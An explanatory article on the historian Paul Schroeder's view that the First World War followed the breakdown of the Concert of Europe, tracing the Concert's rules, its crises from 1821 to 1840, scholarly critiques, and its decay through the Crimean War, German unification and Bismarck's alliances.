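# Paul Schroeder's explanation of the First World War: the breakdown of the European system and the end of the Concert of Europe

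## What was the Concert of Europe, and how did war come in 1914?

The Concert of Europe was the informal practice by which the great powers settled European questions together, often in conference. It grew out of the peace of 1815 and survived, much weakened, until 1914. Paul W. Schroeder (1927–2020), an American historian of diplomacy, put its decay at the centre of his explanation of the First World War. He argued that war came because the rules and habits the powers had used to manage earlier crises had broken down. He accepted that Austria-Hungary and Germany started the crisis of July 1914 but denied that this explains the war.

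### The great powers and their alliances

For most of the nineteenth century Europe had five great powers: Britain, France, Russia, Austria and Prussia. Austria became Austria-Hungary, often called the Dual Monarchy, in 1867, when the Habsburg emperor gave Hungary its own government. Prussia brought most of the other German states into a German Empire in 1871. Historians usually count Italy as a sixth great power after its unification, though it was much weaker than the others. The Ottoman Empire was mostly outside this group, and its slow retreat from south-eastern Europe caused many of the crises that the great powers had to handle.

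The Congress of Vienna (1814–15) ended more than twenty years of war against revolutionary France and then Napoleon. The victors redrew the map of Europe but left France roughly its old borders. They also agreed to keep meeting about matters of common concern, which began the Concert of Europe, and three years later they admitted France to their consultations. The Concert had no charter or staff. When a dispute threatened the peace, ministers or ambassadors of the powers conferred and looked for terms that all could accept. In *Necessary conditions and World War I as an unavoidable war*, Schroeder described European politics as sliding from conservative cooperation among monarchs against war, revolution and territorial change after 1815 to almost unrestrained competition by 1914.

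The Concert did not end war among its members. They fought in the Crimea in 1853–56, in Italy in 1859, and over the future of Germany in 1866 and 1870–71. But after 1871, no two of them fought each other in Europe for forty-three years. The historian Annika Mombauer points out in *July Crisis 1914*, an article in the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, that they still usually settled crises through conferences and mediation, even in the tense last years of peace.

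By 1914 the six powers had sorted themselves into two groups.

| Power | Group | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Triple Alliance | Alliance with Austria-Hungary from 1879 |
| Austria-Hungary | Triple Alliance | Alliance with Germany from 1879 |
| Italy | Triple Alliance | Joined the other two in 1882; stayed neutral in 1914 |
| France | Triple Entente | Alliance with Russia from 1894 |
| Russia | Triple Entente | Alliance with France from 1894 |
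| Britain | Triple Entente | Settled colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907; no treaty duty to fight beside either |

Italy stayed out when the war began, so Germany and Austria-Hungary together are usually called the Central Powers. The other side is called the Entente, French for "understanding".

Serbia, a small state outside both groups, provided the occasion for war. It had nearly doubled its territory in the two Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and its population had grown from 3 million to 4.5 million. Its government wanted to unite the Serbs who still lived outside its borders, many of them in Austria-Hungary and above all in Bosnia, which Austria-Hungary had annexed in 1908. Because Austria-Hungary was a multinational empire, this ambition threatened its existence. Russia saw itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples, so a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia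 was always likely to involve Russia and, through the alliances, Germany and France.

### The July Crisis

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo, the Bosnian capital. Princip and his fellow conspirators had trained in Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and had smuggled weapons from a Serbian state arsenal into Bosnia. They had help from the Black Hand, a secret society of Serbian officers whose members included the head of Serbian military intelligence. According to Mombauer, the Serbian government knew something of the plot beforehand but did not sanction it. Leaders in Vienna blamed Serbia before they had much evidence. The chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, called for mobilisation against Serbia the next day. The foreign minister, Leopold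 von Berchtold, also thought it was a good time to deal with Serbia, but the government first had to know whether Germany would support it.

Germany gave its answer on 5 July. An Austro-Hungarian envoy, Alexander Hoyos, had travelled to Berlin, and the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support whatever measures Austria-Hungary chose to take against Serbia, a promise historians call the "blank cheque". Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, lists the assumptions behind it, most of which turned out to be wrong. The German leaders expected Austria-Hungary to strike at once and present Europe with a fait accompli. They thought Russia was unready for a general war, and they doubted that the tsar would defend a state with links to the murder of an heir to a throne. On 5 July Bethmann Hollweg thought a European war was possible but not probable,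 and he preferred to have it in 1914 rather than some years later.

Austria-Hungary did not strike at once. At a council on 7 July its ministers agreed, over the objections of the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, to provoke a war by sending Serbia demands that it would almost certainly refuse. Then they waited. Many soldiers were away on harvest leave, and the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was due in the Russian capital, St Petersburg, for a state visit that the Western Front Association's *The July crisis, 1914* dates to 20–23 July. The ministers wanted him at sea on his way home, where he could not easily concert a reply with the Russians. In the meantime Vienna and Berlin kept up an appearance of calm and sent leading officials on holiday. Nearly four weeks of the crisis had gone by before the other powers saw the terms, and from that point events moved very fast:

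- **23 July.** At six in the evening the Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade delivered the ultimatum, with forty-eight hours for a reply. Serbia was to suppress publications and societies hostile to Austria-Hungary, dismiss the officers and officials whom Vienna held responsible for propaganda, and let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in putting down subversion on Serbian soil.
- **25 July.** Serbia accepted almost all of the demands. The Austro-Hungarian minister, who had instructions to break off relations whatever the reply, left Belgrade. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed a conference, and kept proposing it, but Berlin gave the idea only half-hearted support and Vienna did not take it up.
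- **26 July.** Russia put into force its "period preparatory to war", a set of preliminary military measures that its government had approved the day before.
- **28 July.** Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia and began to bombard Belgrade.
- **30 July.** Russia ordered general mobilisation, the calling up of its reserves and their movement towards the frontiers.
- **1 August.** Germany mobilised and declared war on Russia.
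- **2–3 August.** German troops entered Luxembourg, and Germany declared war on France.
- **4 August.** Germany invaded Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany.

A Balkan quarrel led to an invasion of Belgium because of Germany's war plan. Germany expected to fight Russia and France at the same time, and its general staff planned to defeat France first by marching through Belgium while the larger Russian army was still assembling. War with Russia therefore meant an immediate attack in the west. The great powers had jointly guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, so the German army's first large operation broke one of the Concert's own settlements. Mulligan relates that in late July, when general war became probable, Bethmann Hollweg and Emperor Wilhelm II had tried and failed to qualify their promise to Vienna.

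### Schroeder and his works

Schroeder came from Cleveland, Ohio, and trained for the Lutheran ministry, as his father had. He served as a pastor until 1954. In a sermon many years later he called himself "not unfrocked, just unsuited". Katherine Aaslestad quotes the remark in the American Historical Association's *Paul W. Schroeder* (2021). He taught at the University of Illinois from 1963 until he retired in 1997. His early books covered American relations with Japan in 1941 and the diplomacy of Metternich, the Austrian statesman who presided over the Congress of Vienna. Late in life he also wrote in political magazines against the American invasion of Iraq. The diplomatic historian Hamish Scott called him "by far the leading historian of international relations of the past generation".

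Six of his works matter most for the origins of the First World War:

- *Austria, Great Britain, and the Crimean War* (1972), a book whose subtitle, *The Destruction of the European Concert*, gives its conclusion.
- "World War I as Galloping Gertie" (1972), the article in which he first set out his explanation of 1914 at length. Galloping Gertie was the nickname of a suspension bridge in Washington State that twisted itself apart in the wind in 1940.
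- *The Transformation of European Politics, 1763–1848* (1994), his large history of how the Vienna settlement came about and why it lasted.
- "Embedded Counterfactuals and World War I as an Unavoidable War" (2004), an essay on the might-have-beens that historians take for granted when they explain the war. *Necessary conditions and World War I as an unavoidable war* is a version of the same essay.
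- "Stealing Horses to Great Applause" (2007), a chapter in *An Improbable War?*, a volume in which historians tested the idea that war in 1914 had been unlikely.
- *Stealing Horses to Great Applause* (2025), a posthumous collection with an introduction by the historian Perry Anderson. It includes a long unpublished paper on the conflict as "the last 18th-century war". The publisher's description, Verso Books' *Stealing Horses*, traces the title to an old Spanish adage, which Schroeder applied to the powers' seizure of colonies.

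### Starting a crisis and causing a war

Much of what Schroeder wrote about 1914 depends on the distinction between who initiated the July Crisis and what caused the war. In *Prudence vs Recklessness*, an excerpt from the posthumous collection, Schroeder (2025) observed that historians had long agreed that the Central Powers initiated the crisis. Most scholars put Germany first, while he put Austria-Hungary first. Historians still disputed "what aims, decisions, drives, and actions by which powers genuinely caused the war".

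Schroeder attributed the war to "a general breakdown of the international system and its collective restraints and rules". He used "international system" to mean the shared rules, understandings and practices within which states pursue their separate aims. Once these had gone, two powers concluded that they had to act forcefully against the growing threats around them, even at grave risk of general war, and the others concluded that they had to respond in kind. He knew that this was a minority view.

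Schroeder disagreed with what he saw as the majority view among historians, that the main force behind events was Germany's ambition to dominate Europe and become a world power alongside the British, Russian and American empires. He partly agreed with explanations based on the distribution of power. In *Necessary conditions*, he accepted that the distribution of power and opportunity shaped outcomes before 1914 more than the character of any one state did, but he argued that the decisive cause of the war was the powers' shared beliefs about how international politics worked.

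Schroeder conceded much to the majority. In the same essay he insisted that the Central Powers aimed at a local war and knowingly risked a general one, and that without their move no war would have broken out at that time. To show how someone could grant all this and still reject the usual verdict, he imagined an inquiry into a fatal car accident. A car full of passengers has gone over a cliff on a mountain road, and the inquiry blames two passengers who tried to seize the wheel. Proof that the brakes were bad, or that the car was already heading for the edge, would not clear them. But an investigator might be able to establish what sort of driving the road required, and show that nobody struggling for the wheel drove that way because each cared more about controlling the car than about arriving safely. If the two had also grabbed the wheel convinced that it was their last chance to escape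 being kidnapped and perhaps killed, Schroeder thought the verdict might be technically correct but still misleading.

The analogy requires only that the two passengers be convinced of the danger, and they could be wrong. Schroeder saw that his case needed more. He wrote that the key question was whether the Central Powers had another course in 1914 that would have reasonably met their security needs, under the existing rules, without risking a major war. If they had one, they chose an avoidable war, and the distinction between starting a war and causing it matters much less. Mombauer leans towards that conclusion. She stresses that the leaders in Vienna ruled out a diplomatic victory in advance because they considered it worthless, and that even if all the governments bore some responsibility, they did not bear it equally. Her evidence about what the leaders in Vienna wanted is strong, and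 Schroeder did not contest that part. But his explanation also depends on the other powers being unwilling to let Austria-Hungary have a diplomatic victory worth accepting, which is harder to establish.

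## How did the Concert restrain the great powers?

Schroeder argued that the international system broke down in 1914, which implies that it had once worked, and he spent much of his career explaining how it did. He took his idea of a system as shared rules and practices, rather than a common purpose, from the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* lists among Oakeshott's contributions a distinction between thinking of a state as a corporate enterprise with its own purpose and thinking of it as an association under noninstrumental laws, which govern how people behave towards one another but not what they pursue. Oakeshott called the second kind civil association. Its members have no common goal, much as speakers of a language share a grammar but have different things to say.

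The great powers remained rivals after 1815. Britain and France competed in Spain and the Mediterranean, Austria and France in Italy, Austria and Prussia in Germany, and Austria and Russia in the Balkans. But Schroeder argues in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914* that they now competed for influence and spheres of interest, and no longer tried to take each other's territory or eliminate a rival.

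Schroeder called this a systemic explanation, but he used the word differently from Kenneth Waltz, with whom political scientists usually associate it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz explained recurrent war by the structure of the international system, which he defined by the absence of any authority above the states and the distribution of power among them. He deliberately left out beliefs and customs. By that definition very little changed in 1815, because Europe had about five great powers and no government over them both before and after. Yet the powers behaved very differently, and Schroeder argued in *The 19th-Century International System* (1986) that the difference lay in what the prevailing system allowed statesmen to do and prevented them from doing. He could therefore agree with Waltz that the character of individual states and leaders explains too little, and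 still reject Waltz's account of what a system is.

A historian who defines a system by its rules risks arguing in a circle, by inferring the rules from good behaviour and then using them to explain that behaviour. To avoid this, Schroeder needed independent evidence that the powers recognised the rules, and evidence that they sometimes kept to them even when this meant a real sacrifice.

### The rules

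Some of that evidence is in the treaties. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) traces the main rules through the agreements of 1814–18.

- **Joint decision by the great powers.** In a secret clause of the First Treaty of Paris (May 1814), Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia reserved the main decisions about Europe's future to themselves. France made it five in 1818.
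- **No unilateral change to the settlement.** The Final Act of the Congress of Vienna (June 1815) gathered the separate territorial bargains into one treaty, so a state that broke one of them put the whole in question. Any change needed the agreement of the powers, or at the very least consultation with them.
- **Conferences.** In the Quadruple Alliance of November 1815 the four victors agreed to meet periodically to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe. By custom, a power was not supposed to refuse a conference when a dispute endangered the peace.

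Lascurettes adds a preference for conservative governments, but the powers never all shared it. Britain would not accept a general right to put down revolutions. Müller (2019), in *The Concert of Europe*, warns against confusing the Concert with the Holy Alliance, the looser league in which Russia, Austria and Prussia opposed revolution.

The powers wrote down almost nothing about procedure. According to Müller, no member had a veto. A power that disagreed but had no overwhelming interest at stake could stand aside and let the others act. This prevented much deadlock, but a majority could also go ahead without a member that cared more than the others had realised.

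In return for these duties, the Concert guaranteed each great power's existence, status and vital interests. Schroeder contrasts this with the eighteenth century, when plans to partition a great power or reduce it to the second rank were normal, and every government had reason to strike before its rivals did.

### Political equilibrium and grouping

Schroeder called the condition that these guarantees protected "political equilibrium", a balance of rights, security, status and duties rather than of strength. In an ordinary balance of power, when one state grows, others arm, ally or demand compensation. A conference could upset political equilibrium by humiliating a great power, even if no territory changed hands. Prussia counted as an equal member although it was much the weakest of the victors, and France joined as an equal little more than three years after Waterloo. Schroeder compared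 international politics in the late eighteenth century to high-stakes poker, which Napoleon turned into Russian roulette, and the system that followed to contract bridge.

In the eighteenth century, a government that feared a rival looked for allies against it. After 1815 it more often tried to restrain the rival by drawing it into joint action, which diplomats of the time called "grouping". *The Conduct of Conduct* (McMillan, 2007) describes several ways of doing this. The powers could declare a local quarrel a European question, which gave all of them a say in it. A power could join an action it disliked to influence how far it went. The powers could also authorise one of them to act for the rest, as they did in 1821 when Austria sent troops to put down a revolution in Naples. A council of allied ministers then returned to Naples with the restored king to supervise his government.

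Alliances changed too. An eighteenth-century government valued an ally for a specific service, usually against a specific enemy, and could replace it with any other ally able to do the same job. A restraining alliance did not allow such a replacement, because its purpose was to gain influence over one particular partner. Russia worried the other powers most often. McMillan quotes Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary for most of the 1830s, who preferred a collective declaration on the Near East to separate ones because it "would give us some hold over Russia". McMillan also warns that these methods failed all the time. Diplomats' frequent use of them shows what they considered normal, but is little evidence of whether the methods kept the peace.

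### Russia and the Ottoman Empire, 1821–23

The settlement of 1815 did not cover the Ottoman Empire. Schroeder explains that proposals to include it failed because Russia did not want to submit its grievances against the Turks to European control, and Metternich regarded the Balkans as part of Asia. *A Priceless Grace?*, an article based on Ottoman and European archives, shows, however, that the Ottoman government first proposed bringing its disputes with Russia into the Vienna talks and later rejected the idea itself. When the Greeks rebelled in 1821, the sultan therefore had no European guarantee against a Russian attack.

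In March of that year Alexander Ypsilantis, a Greek officer in the Russian service, crossed from Russia into the Ottoman principality of Moldavia with a small force and promised his followers Russian help. Tsar Alexander I was at Laibach, now Ljubljana, attending a congress with Metternich on the Italian revolutions. The tsar disowned Ypsilantis, whose expedition soon collapsed. But a second uprising in southern Greece took hold, and the Ottoman reprisals gave Russia grievances of its own. On Easter Sunday the authorities in Constantinople hanged the patriarch, the head of the Orthodox Church in the empire. They obstructed the shipping that carried southern Russia's grain through the Straits, and they kept troops in Moldavia and neighbouring Wallachia, where Russia had treaty rights. In July the Russian ambassador delivered an ultimatum. He received no acceptable answer and left Constantinople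 in August.

Russia now had a legal case for war, a religious cause that was popular at home, and an enemy already fighting a rebellion. Ioannis Capodistrias, the Greek-born minister who co-directed the tsar's foreign policy, pressed him to act, and an eighteenth-century ruler probably would have.

Metternich and the British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, both feared a Russian advance on Constantinople. They appealed to the tsar as the leading member of an alliance he had helped to create, rather than forming a coalition against him. Castlereagh wrote to him in July 1821 that the Greek rising belonged to the same revolutionary movement that the allies were resisting elsewhere. In October Castlereagh and Metternich met in Hanover and agreed to separate Russia's treaty rights from the cause of the Greeks. The allies would support Russia at Constantinople over the principalities, the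 shipping and the protection of churches, but they would not support the tsar if he went to war for the Greeks. The British ambassador to the sultan, Lord Strangford, spent much of the next year pressing Russia's claims on Ottoman ministers, and in 1822 the sultan agreed to begin withdrawing his troops from the principalities. Capodistrias left his post that summer. At the Congress of Verona in the autumn the tsar stayed with his allies, and the Greek envoys could not get a hearing. Russia and the Ottomans were still arguing over details in 1823, but the danger of immediate war had passed.

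Castlereagh knew that the method depended on staying close to Russia. McMillan relates that in the summer of 1822 Castlereagh worried that a proposed conference on the revolution in Spain might publicly expose how far apart Britain and Russia were on the Near East. He was just as careful with the Turks. He wrote that if Britain had to treat the Greeks as a belligerent, it must do so "with caution and without ostentation", or the Turks would stop listening.

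Russia gave up the most. It passed up a war it had good reason to expect to win and lost much of its standing among Orthodox Christians. Britain and Austria used up influence at Constantinople by pressing the claims of Russia, their rival. France and Prussia had little at stake and gave up little. The powers left the Greeks, who were not part of the Concert, to fight alone.

Schroeder attributes the avoidance of war between Russia and Turkey to Russian self-restraint and to Concert diplomacy led by Britain and Austria. The tsar's motives are less clear. The French writer and diplomat Chateaubriand, who was at the Congress of Verona, later reported him as saying that a war with Turkey would have suited Russia's interests and Russian opinion, but that he had seen the mark of revolution in the Greek rising. If the report is accurate, the tsar gave up a war he thought would benefit Russia for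 the sake of the alliance. But fear of revolution moved him at least as much as any rule about consulting the other powers. After he died in 1825, the restraint lasted only until 1828, when Russia went to war with Turkey.

### Belgium in 1830–31 and the Mehemet Ali crisis of 1840

In August 1830 the Belgians rose against the United Netherlands, a kingdom the powers had created in 1815 largely as a barrier against France. A month earlier a revolution in Paris had put a new king, Louis-Philippe, on the French throne. French intervention for the Belgians, or Prussian intervention for the Dutch king, could easily have started a general war. Instead, the five powers met at a conference in London from November, agreed before the end of the year that Belgium should be independent, and then made it permanently neutral.

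| Power | What it gave up | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The barrier kingdom it had promoted in 1815 | A neutral Belgium would also keep France out |
| France | Annexing Belgian land, and the Belgian crown for Louis-Philippe's son | The new monarchy needed acceptance by the other powers |
| Prussia | Armed help for the Dutch king | It did not want to fight France without Russia |
| Russia | Armed help for the Dutch king, whose heir had married the tsar's sister | From November a revolt in Poland occupied its army |
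| Austria | The principle that subjects may not depose a lawful king | It had revolts in Italy to deal with |

The agreement nearly collapsed the next summer. On 2 August 1831 the Dutch army invaded Belgium, and the new Belgian king, Leopold, appealed to France. A French army set out within days. As McMillan describes it, the London conference hurriedly issued a protocol on 6 August that turned the French march into an action on the conference's behalf. The protocol forbade the French to occupy the fortresses of Maastricht and Venlo and obliged them to leave once they had restored the armistice. The army crossed the frontier the following morning. This was a rapid case of grouping, in which the other powers, unable to stop the French, gave them a limited mandate. When the French were slow to leave, Palmerston warned Paris that staying would mean war.

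In the crisis of 1840, the other great powers acted together to restrain France. Mehemet Ali, who governed Egypt in the sultan's name, had taken Syria and in 1839 destroyed an Ottoman army. That July the five powers sent the sultan's government a joint note taking control of the settlement. But France favoured Mehemet Ali and wanted him to keep Syria. Palmerston distrusted French aims and preferred to work with Russia. On 15 July 1840 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia signed a convention in London without France. It offered Mehemet Ali hereditary rule of Egypt but lifetime rule of only part of Syria. The French government began to prepare for war.

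Schroeder thinks the quarrel was about leadership in the Concert. He argues that France had always wanted joint action to protect the sultan and reacted mainly out of wounded honour. Its military preparations were largely bluff. The four other powers held together, Louis-Philippe dismissed his prime minister, and Austria and Prussia helped France back down without disgrace. British and Austrian forces drove Mehemet Ali out of Syria, though he kept Egypt. Russia made the least visible concession. It had become the sultan's special protector under a treaty of 1833, and it let that treaty lapse in favour of a joint agreement on the Straits, which France signed with the other four in 1841. Metternich had wanted such an agreement for years.

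### How peaceful was the period?

Schroeder also supports his case with the absence of war between great powers from 1815 to 1854. For a numerical comparison with the eighteenth century, he used the political scientist Jack Levy's figures for battlefield deaths in European wars.

| Period | Battlefield deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1715–1792 | 1,858,000 | about 24,100 |
| 1815–1914 | 635,000 | about 6,400 |

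The annual rate in the earlier period was a little under four times the later one. After adjusting for Europe's population, which nearly doubled between the two periods, Schroeder put the ratio at between 7:1 and 8:1. He left out the wars of 1792–1815, which would have made the eighteenth century look far worse, to avoid the objection that he should then count the First World War in the nineteenth. He also warned that such statistics are unreliable, and that weapons, tactics and medical care all changed. The gap is still wide enough to show that the nineteenth century was less violent, even if the figures contain large errors, but it does not explain why.

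The usual explanation for the peace after 1815 was that Europe was exhausted by the Napoleonic Wars and afraid of revolution. Schroeder replied that other great wars had left people just as tired, and that statesmen after 1648, 1713 and 1763 had also wanted a durable peace and failed to get one. He thought the events of 1848–50 were stronger evidence. Revolutions across the continent destroyed much of the conservative solidarity of 1815, and wars broke out in northern Italy and Schleswig-Holstein. Yet no two great powers fought each other, and the international boundaries and treaties remained intact. If the peace had depended on the mood of 1815, it should have ended then. This is a strong argument against explaining the peace by mood alone, but it is weaker against explanations based on power, because the revolutions left Britain and Russia, the two strongest states, almost untouched.

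### Predominance and buffers

Schroeder thought that rules needed favourable conditions to work. Britain and Russia were much stronger and less vulnerable than the other three powers, and he accepted that the two settled matters when they worked together. He called this a dual hegemony, British in the west and Russian in the east. The other powers could accept it because it usually stayed in the background and left them smaller spheres of their own. Britain's control of the seas also kept colonial quarrels out of European politics. At Vienna the British refused to discuss maritime law, and the continental states chose to tolerate this. It helped that, as British trade became freer, Britain guarded sea lanes that everyone could use.

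The other condition was geographical. Schroeder gave much weight to smaller states, such as Switzerland and the Netherlands, that kept the great powers apart and also gave them something to manage together. He called these states intermediary bodies. The most important was the German Confederation, a league of German states that Austria and Prussia had to lead jointly. It threatened nobody and kept the rivalry between those two powers manageable for almost half a century. The statesmen of 1815 had not planned all of this and, in Schroeder's words, "aimed for two and achieved six or seven".

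These admissions make the theory more believable but harder to test. In 1840 the four-power group held firm against France, as expected under the rules, but it included both Britain and Russia, and France could not have beaten them.

### Was the Concert a myth?

The political scientist Korina Kagan made the most direct attack on this account in her 1997 article "The Myth of the European Concert". She looked for the norms that the Concert's admirers attribute to it in the powers' handling of the Eastern Question, where their interests clashed most sharply, and found governments pursuing their own advantage. Lindley, in *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*, quotes her conclusion that the findings "deprive institutionalism of its strongest case in the security area". Institutionalism is the view that shared rules and institutions can change how states behave.

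The later stages of the Greek crisis fit her argument well and show that a state that joins an ally to restrain it can end up helping it. George Canning, who succeeded Castlereagh in 1822, disliked the Concert and worked to undermine it. In 1826–27 he joined Russia, and then France, in intervening for the Greeks, partly to stop Russia from acting alone. The allied fleet destroyed the Ottoman and Egyptian fleet at Navarino, and Russia went to war anyway. Schroeder himself, in the notes to *Did the Vienna Settlement Rest on a Balance of Power?* (2004), cites evidence that Russia used the British partnership for its own ends in those years.

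The crisis of 1821–23 fits Kagan's argument less well, since Russia stayed out of a war it wanted and the allies gave it something in return. Lascurettes replies more broadly that the sceptics have exposed real weaknesses in the literature but haven't explained why leaders spoke and acted so differently from what theories of pure power politics predict.

Lindley takes a position between the two. He studied five early crises, with the partition of Poland in 1772 as a comparison from before the Concert, and concluded that the only real norm was the habit of meeting. This habit was useful because five states need ten bilateral meetings for each to speak to every other, but only one conference. But the powers often used the extra information to threaten each other more efficiently. During the Congress of Vienna, three states made a secret alliance over the future of Poland and Saxony, revealed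 it the next day, and forced the other two to back down. This was the old style of balancing, which Schroeder said the system founded at Vienna had replaced.

Part of this dispute, as Levy pointed out, depends on how one defines "balance of power". If it means that states combine against the strongest among them, Schroeder is right that the period fits badly, because the others never combined against Britain. If it means an arrangement in which no state can dominate and each accepts some limits, then much of what Schroeder calls political equilibrium is a balance of power under another name. Gruner (1992) described the settlement this way, as a reformed balance among many states of different sizes, with built-in checks. Kronenbitter, in an essay on Metternich's adviser Friedrich Gentz, objects that Schroeder's separation of "balance of power" from "political equilibrium" matches contemporary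 usage only to a very limited extent and looks arbitrary. The secret clause of May 1814 supports him because it combines the balance with agreed rules. In it the powers promised "a real and permanent Balance of Power in Europe", to be regulated by principles that they would settle among themselves.

One test of restraint is whether a power ever held back when nobody could stop it. Rendall (2006), in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, examined four crises between 1814 and 1840 and found that the balance of power restrained Russia, Prussia and France, but that all three also restrained themselves. His best example is Russia in 1829, when its army had reached Adrianople, about 150 miles from Constantinople, and the Ottoman Empire looked close to collapse. Russia made a moderate peace and left the sultan on his throne. The tsar's advisers had concluded that a weak neighbour was safer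 than competing with the other powers for its territory. Rendall sees this as the prudence of a state that wants security more than expansion. Schroeder would have said that the powers had learned this prudence by 1815, whereas in the eighteenth century Russia had helped to partition Poland.

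## When and why did the restraints decay?

Historians date the end of the Concert anywhere from the early 1820s to 1914. Some, including Henry Kissinger, choose the early date because Britain had by then fallen out with the three eastern monarchies over how to respond to revolutions, and because Castlereagh killed himself in 1822. Lascurettes points out that after that year the leading statesmen rarely met face to face and left the work to ambassadors. But the early date is hard to defend, since the powers settled disputes over Belgium and the Straits afterwards. Others, including Matthias Schulz, think the Concert lasted until the First World War because the powers kept holding conferences. Lascurettes and Schroeder both put the end in the middle of the century, around the revolutions of 1848 and the Crimean War.

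If the Crimean War had already destroyed the Concert by 1856, the colonial rivalries of the 1890s could not have done so. Schroeder's explanation of 1914 therefore works only if some restraints outlived the original Concert and decayed later.

### The Crimean War

The war grew out of a quarrel between France and Russia over the rights of Catholic and Orthodox clergy in Ottoman Palestine. Tsar Nicholas I demanded a recognised right to protect the sultan's Orthodox subjects, and in July 1853 he sent troops into Moldavia and Wallachia to get it. The powers' representatives in Vienna drafted a compromise, the Vienna Note. Russia accepted it, but the Ottoman government asked for changes, which Russia refused. Then a leaked document showed that Russia interpreted the note as granting everything it had originally wanted, and Britain and France abandoned the note. The Ottomans declared war in October,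 and the British and French joined them in March 1854.

Russia looks most to blame up to this point, and Lascurettes holds the tsar more responsible for the war than anyone else. Schroeder's case against Britain depends mostly on what happened next. In the summer of 1854 Austria demanded that Russia leave the two principalities. The Russians began to withdraw in August, and Austrian troops moved in with the sultan's agreement. Russia's occupation had been the immediate reason for the war, but the British and French still landed in the Crimea in September.

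Austria's foreign minister, Count Buol, kept trying to negotiate a peace. At a conference in Vienna in the spring of 1855, the two sides agreed on most terms but not on how far to limit Russia's fleet in the Black Sea. Austria proposed a compromise, which Lord John Russell, who represented Britain, and the French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, were ready to accept. Their governments rejected it, and both men lost their posts. Palmerston, who had become prime minister that February, wanted much more than the safety of the Ottoman Empire. A year earlier he had sketched a plan for his colleagues that would have taken Finland, Poland, the Crimea and Georgia from Russia.

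In Schroeder's view, British leaders wanted victory in the Crimean War, while Austria wanted a traditional settlement. He argues that the British valued Austria only as a possible military ally and treated its mediation as a nuisance. The Treaty of Paris, which ended the war in March 1856, forbade Russia to keep warships or arsenals on its Black Sea coast. Lascurettes quotes Schroeder's verdict that Britain and France had broken the Concert's first law, "Thou shalt not challenge or seek to humiliate another great power".

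In 1849 the tsar sent an army to help Austria put down the revolt in Hungary. After the Crimean War, Russia wanted to revise the 1856 Treaty of Paris and resented Austria for siding with its enemies. When France and Piedmont fought Austria in 1859, and when Prussia fought it in 1866, Russia did nothing to help Austria. In October 1870, while France and Prussia were at war, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the treaty's Black Sea clauses. The powers met in London early in 1871 and declared that no state could free itself from a treaty without the consent of the others. They then consented to what Russia had already done, so they upheld the rule only in form.

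Schroeder is more convincing about these consequences than about British motives. Lascurettes thinks the Crimean War was more a symptom of the Concert's decline than its cause. The revolutions of 1848 had driven out Metternich, the last of the Concert's founders still in power. The new leaders had less experience of working together and depended more on opinion at home. That explanation fits the failure of the Vienna conference well. Parliament's anger at how badly the war was going had brought down the previous British government in January 1855, and the new prime minister would have taken a serious risk by settling for Austria's terms a few months later. If so, British ministers did break the rule, but later ministers in any parliamentary country would have found it hard to keep.

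### The loss of the smaller states

No European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859. Lascurettes notes that every state that disappeared in the rest of the century did so during the unification of Italy or Germany. The powers had little control over either unification. In 1864 they held a conference in London on the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, which Prussia and Austria were trying to take from Denmark. The conference failed and the fighting resumed. Two years later Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks, dissolved the German Confederation and annexed Hanover and several smaller states. The other powers had not authorised these changes and did not reverse them.

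The German Confederation was the most important of the intermediary bodies that Schroeder thought had kept the great powers apart. With its victory over France in 1870–71, Prussia finished replacing it with a single strong state, Germany. Germany now had long frontiers with France, Russia and Austria-Hungary, and no league of minor states remained to absorb pressure between the powers or give them something to manage together. Germany also took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France, which gave France a lasting grievance and made it likely to join any enemy Germany acquired. In most of Europe, any gain for one great power was now a direct loss for another. The main exception was the Balkans, where the Ottoman retreat was leaving small, ambitious states and both Austria-Hungary and Russia had vital interests.

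The old habits persisted for a time. In 1867 a conference in London kept France and Prussia from fighting over Luxembourg by making the duchy neutral. The other powers also accepted the new Germany and the new Italy as equals with surprisingly little trouble, which Lascurettes counts among the Concert's achievements. Germany's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, who had done the most to overturn the borders of 1815, spent the nineteen years after unification trying to prevent another war.

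### Bismarck's alliances

Bismarck feared that France would find an ally, and that Austria-Hungary and Russia would fight over the Balkans and force him to choose between them. He made treaties with both.

| Treaty | Parties | What it did for Bismarck |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Alliance, 1879 | Germany, Austria-Hungary | Promised help against a Russian attack, and so gave him influence in Vienna |
| Three Emperors' Alliance, 1881 | Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia | Obliged the two rivals to consult each other about the Balkans |
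| Triple Alliance, 1882 | Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy | Kept Italy away from France and quiet on Austria's southern border |
| Reinsurance Treaty, 1887 | Germany, Russia | Promised German neutrality unless Russia attacked Austria-Hungary |

Schroeder regarded alliances as tools for managing allies as well as weapons against enemies, and Bismarck used them in both ways. Bismarck repeatedly told the Austrians that Germany would not support them if they attacked Russia. When generals in Vienna and Berlin talked of a preventive war in the winter of 1887–88, he rejected the idea, and in February 1888 he published the text of the Dual Alliance to show that it was defensive. His way of restraining Austria was close to the grouping of the 1820s.

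Castlereagh and Metternich had restrained Russia in the name of a group to which Russia belonged. Bismarck relied instead on treaties that were mostly secret and all excluded France, and the system depended on him to keep his promises to Vienna and St Petersburg from conflicting. His successors in 1890 thought the promises incompatible and let the Reinsurance Treaty lapse. France and Russia concluded an alliance within four years.

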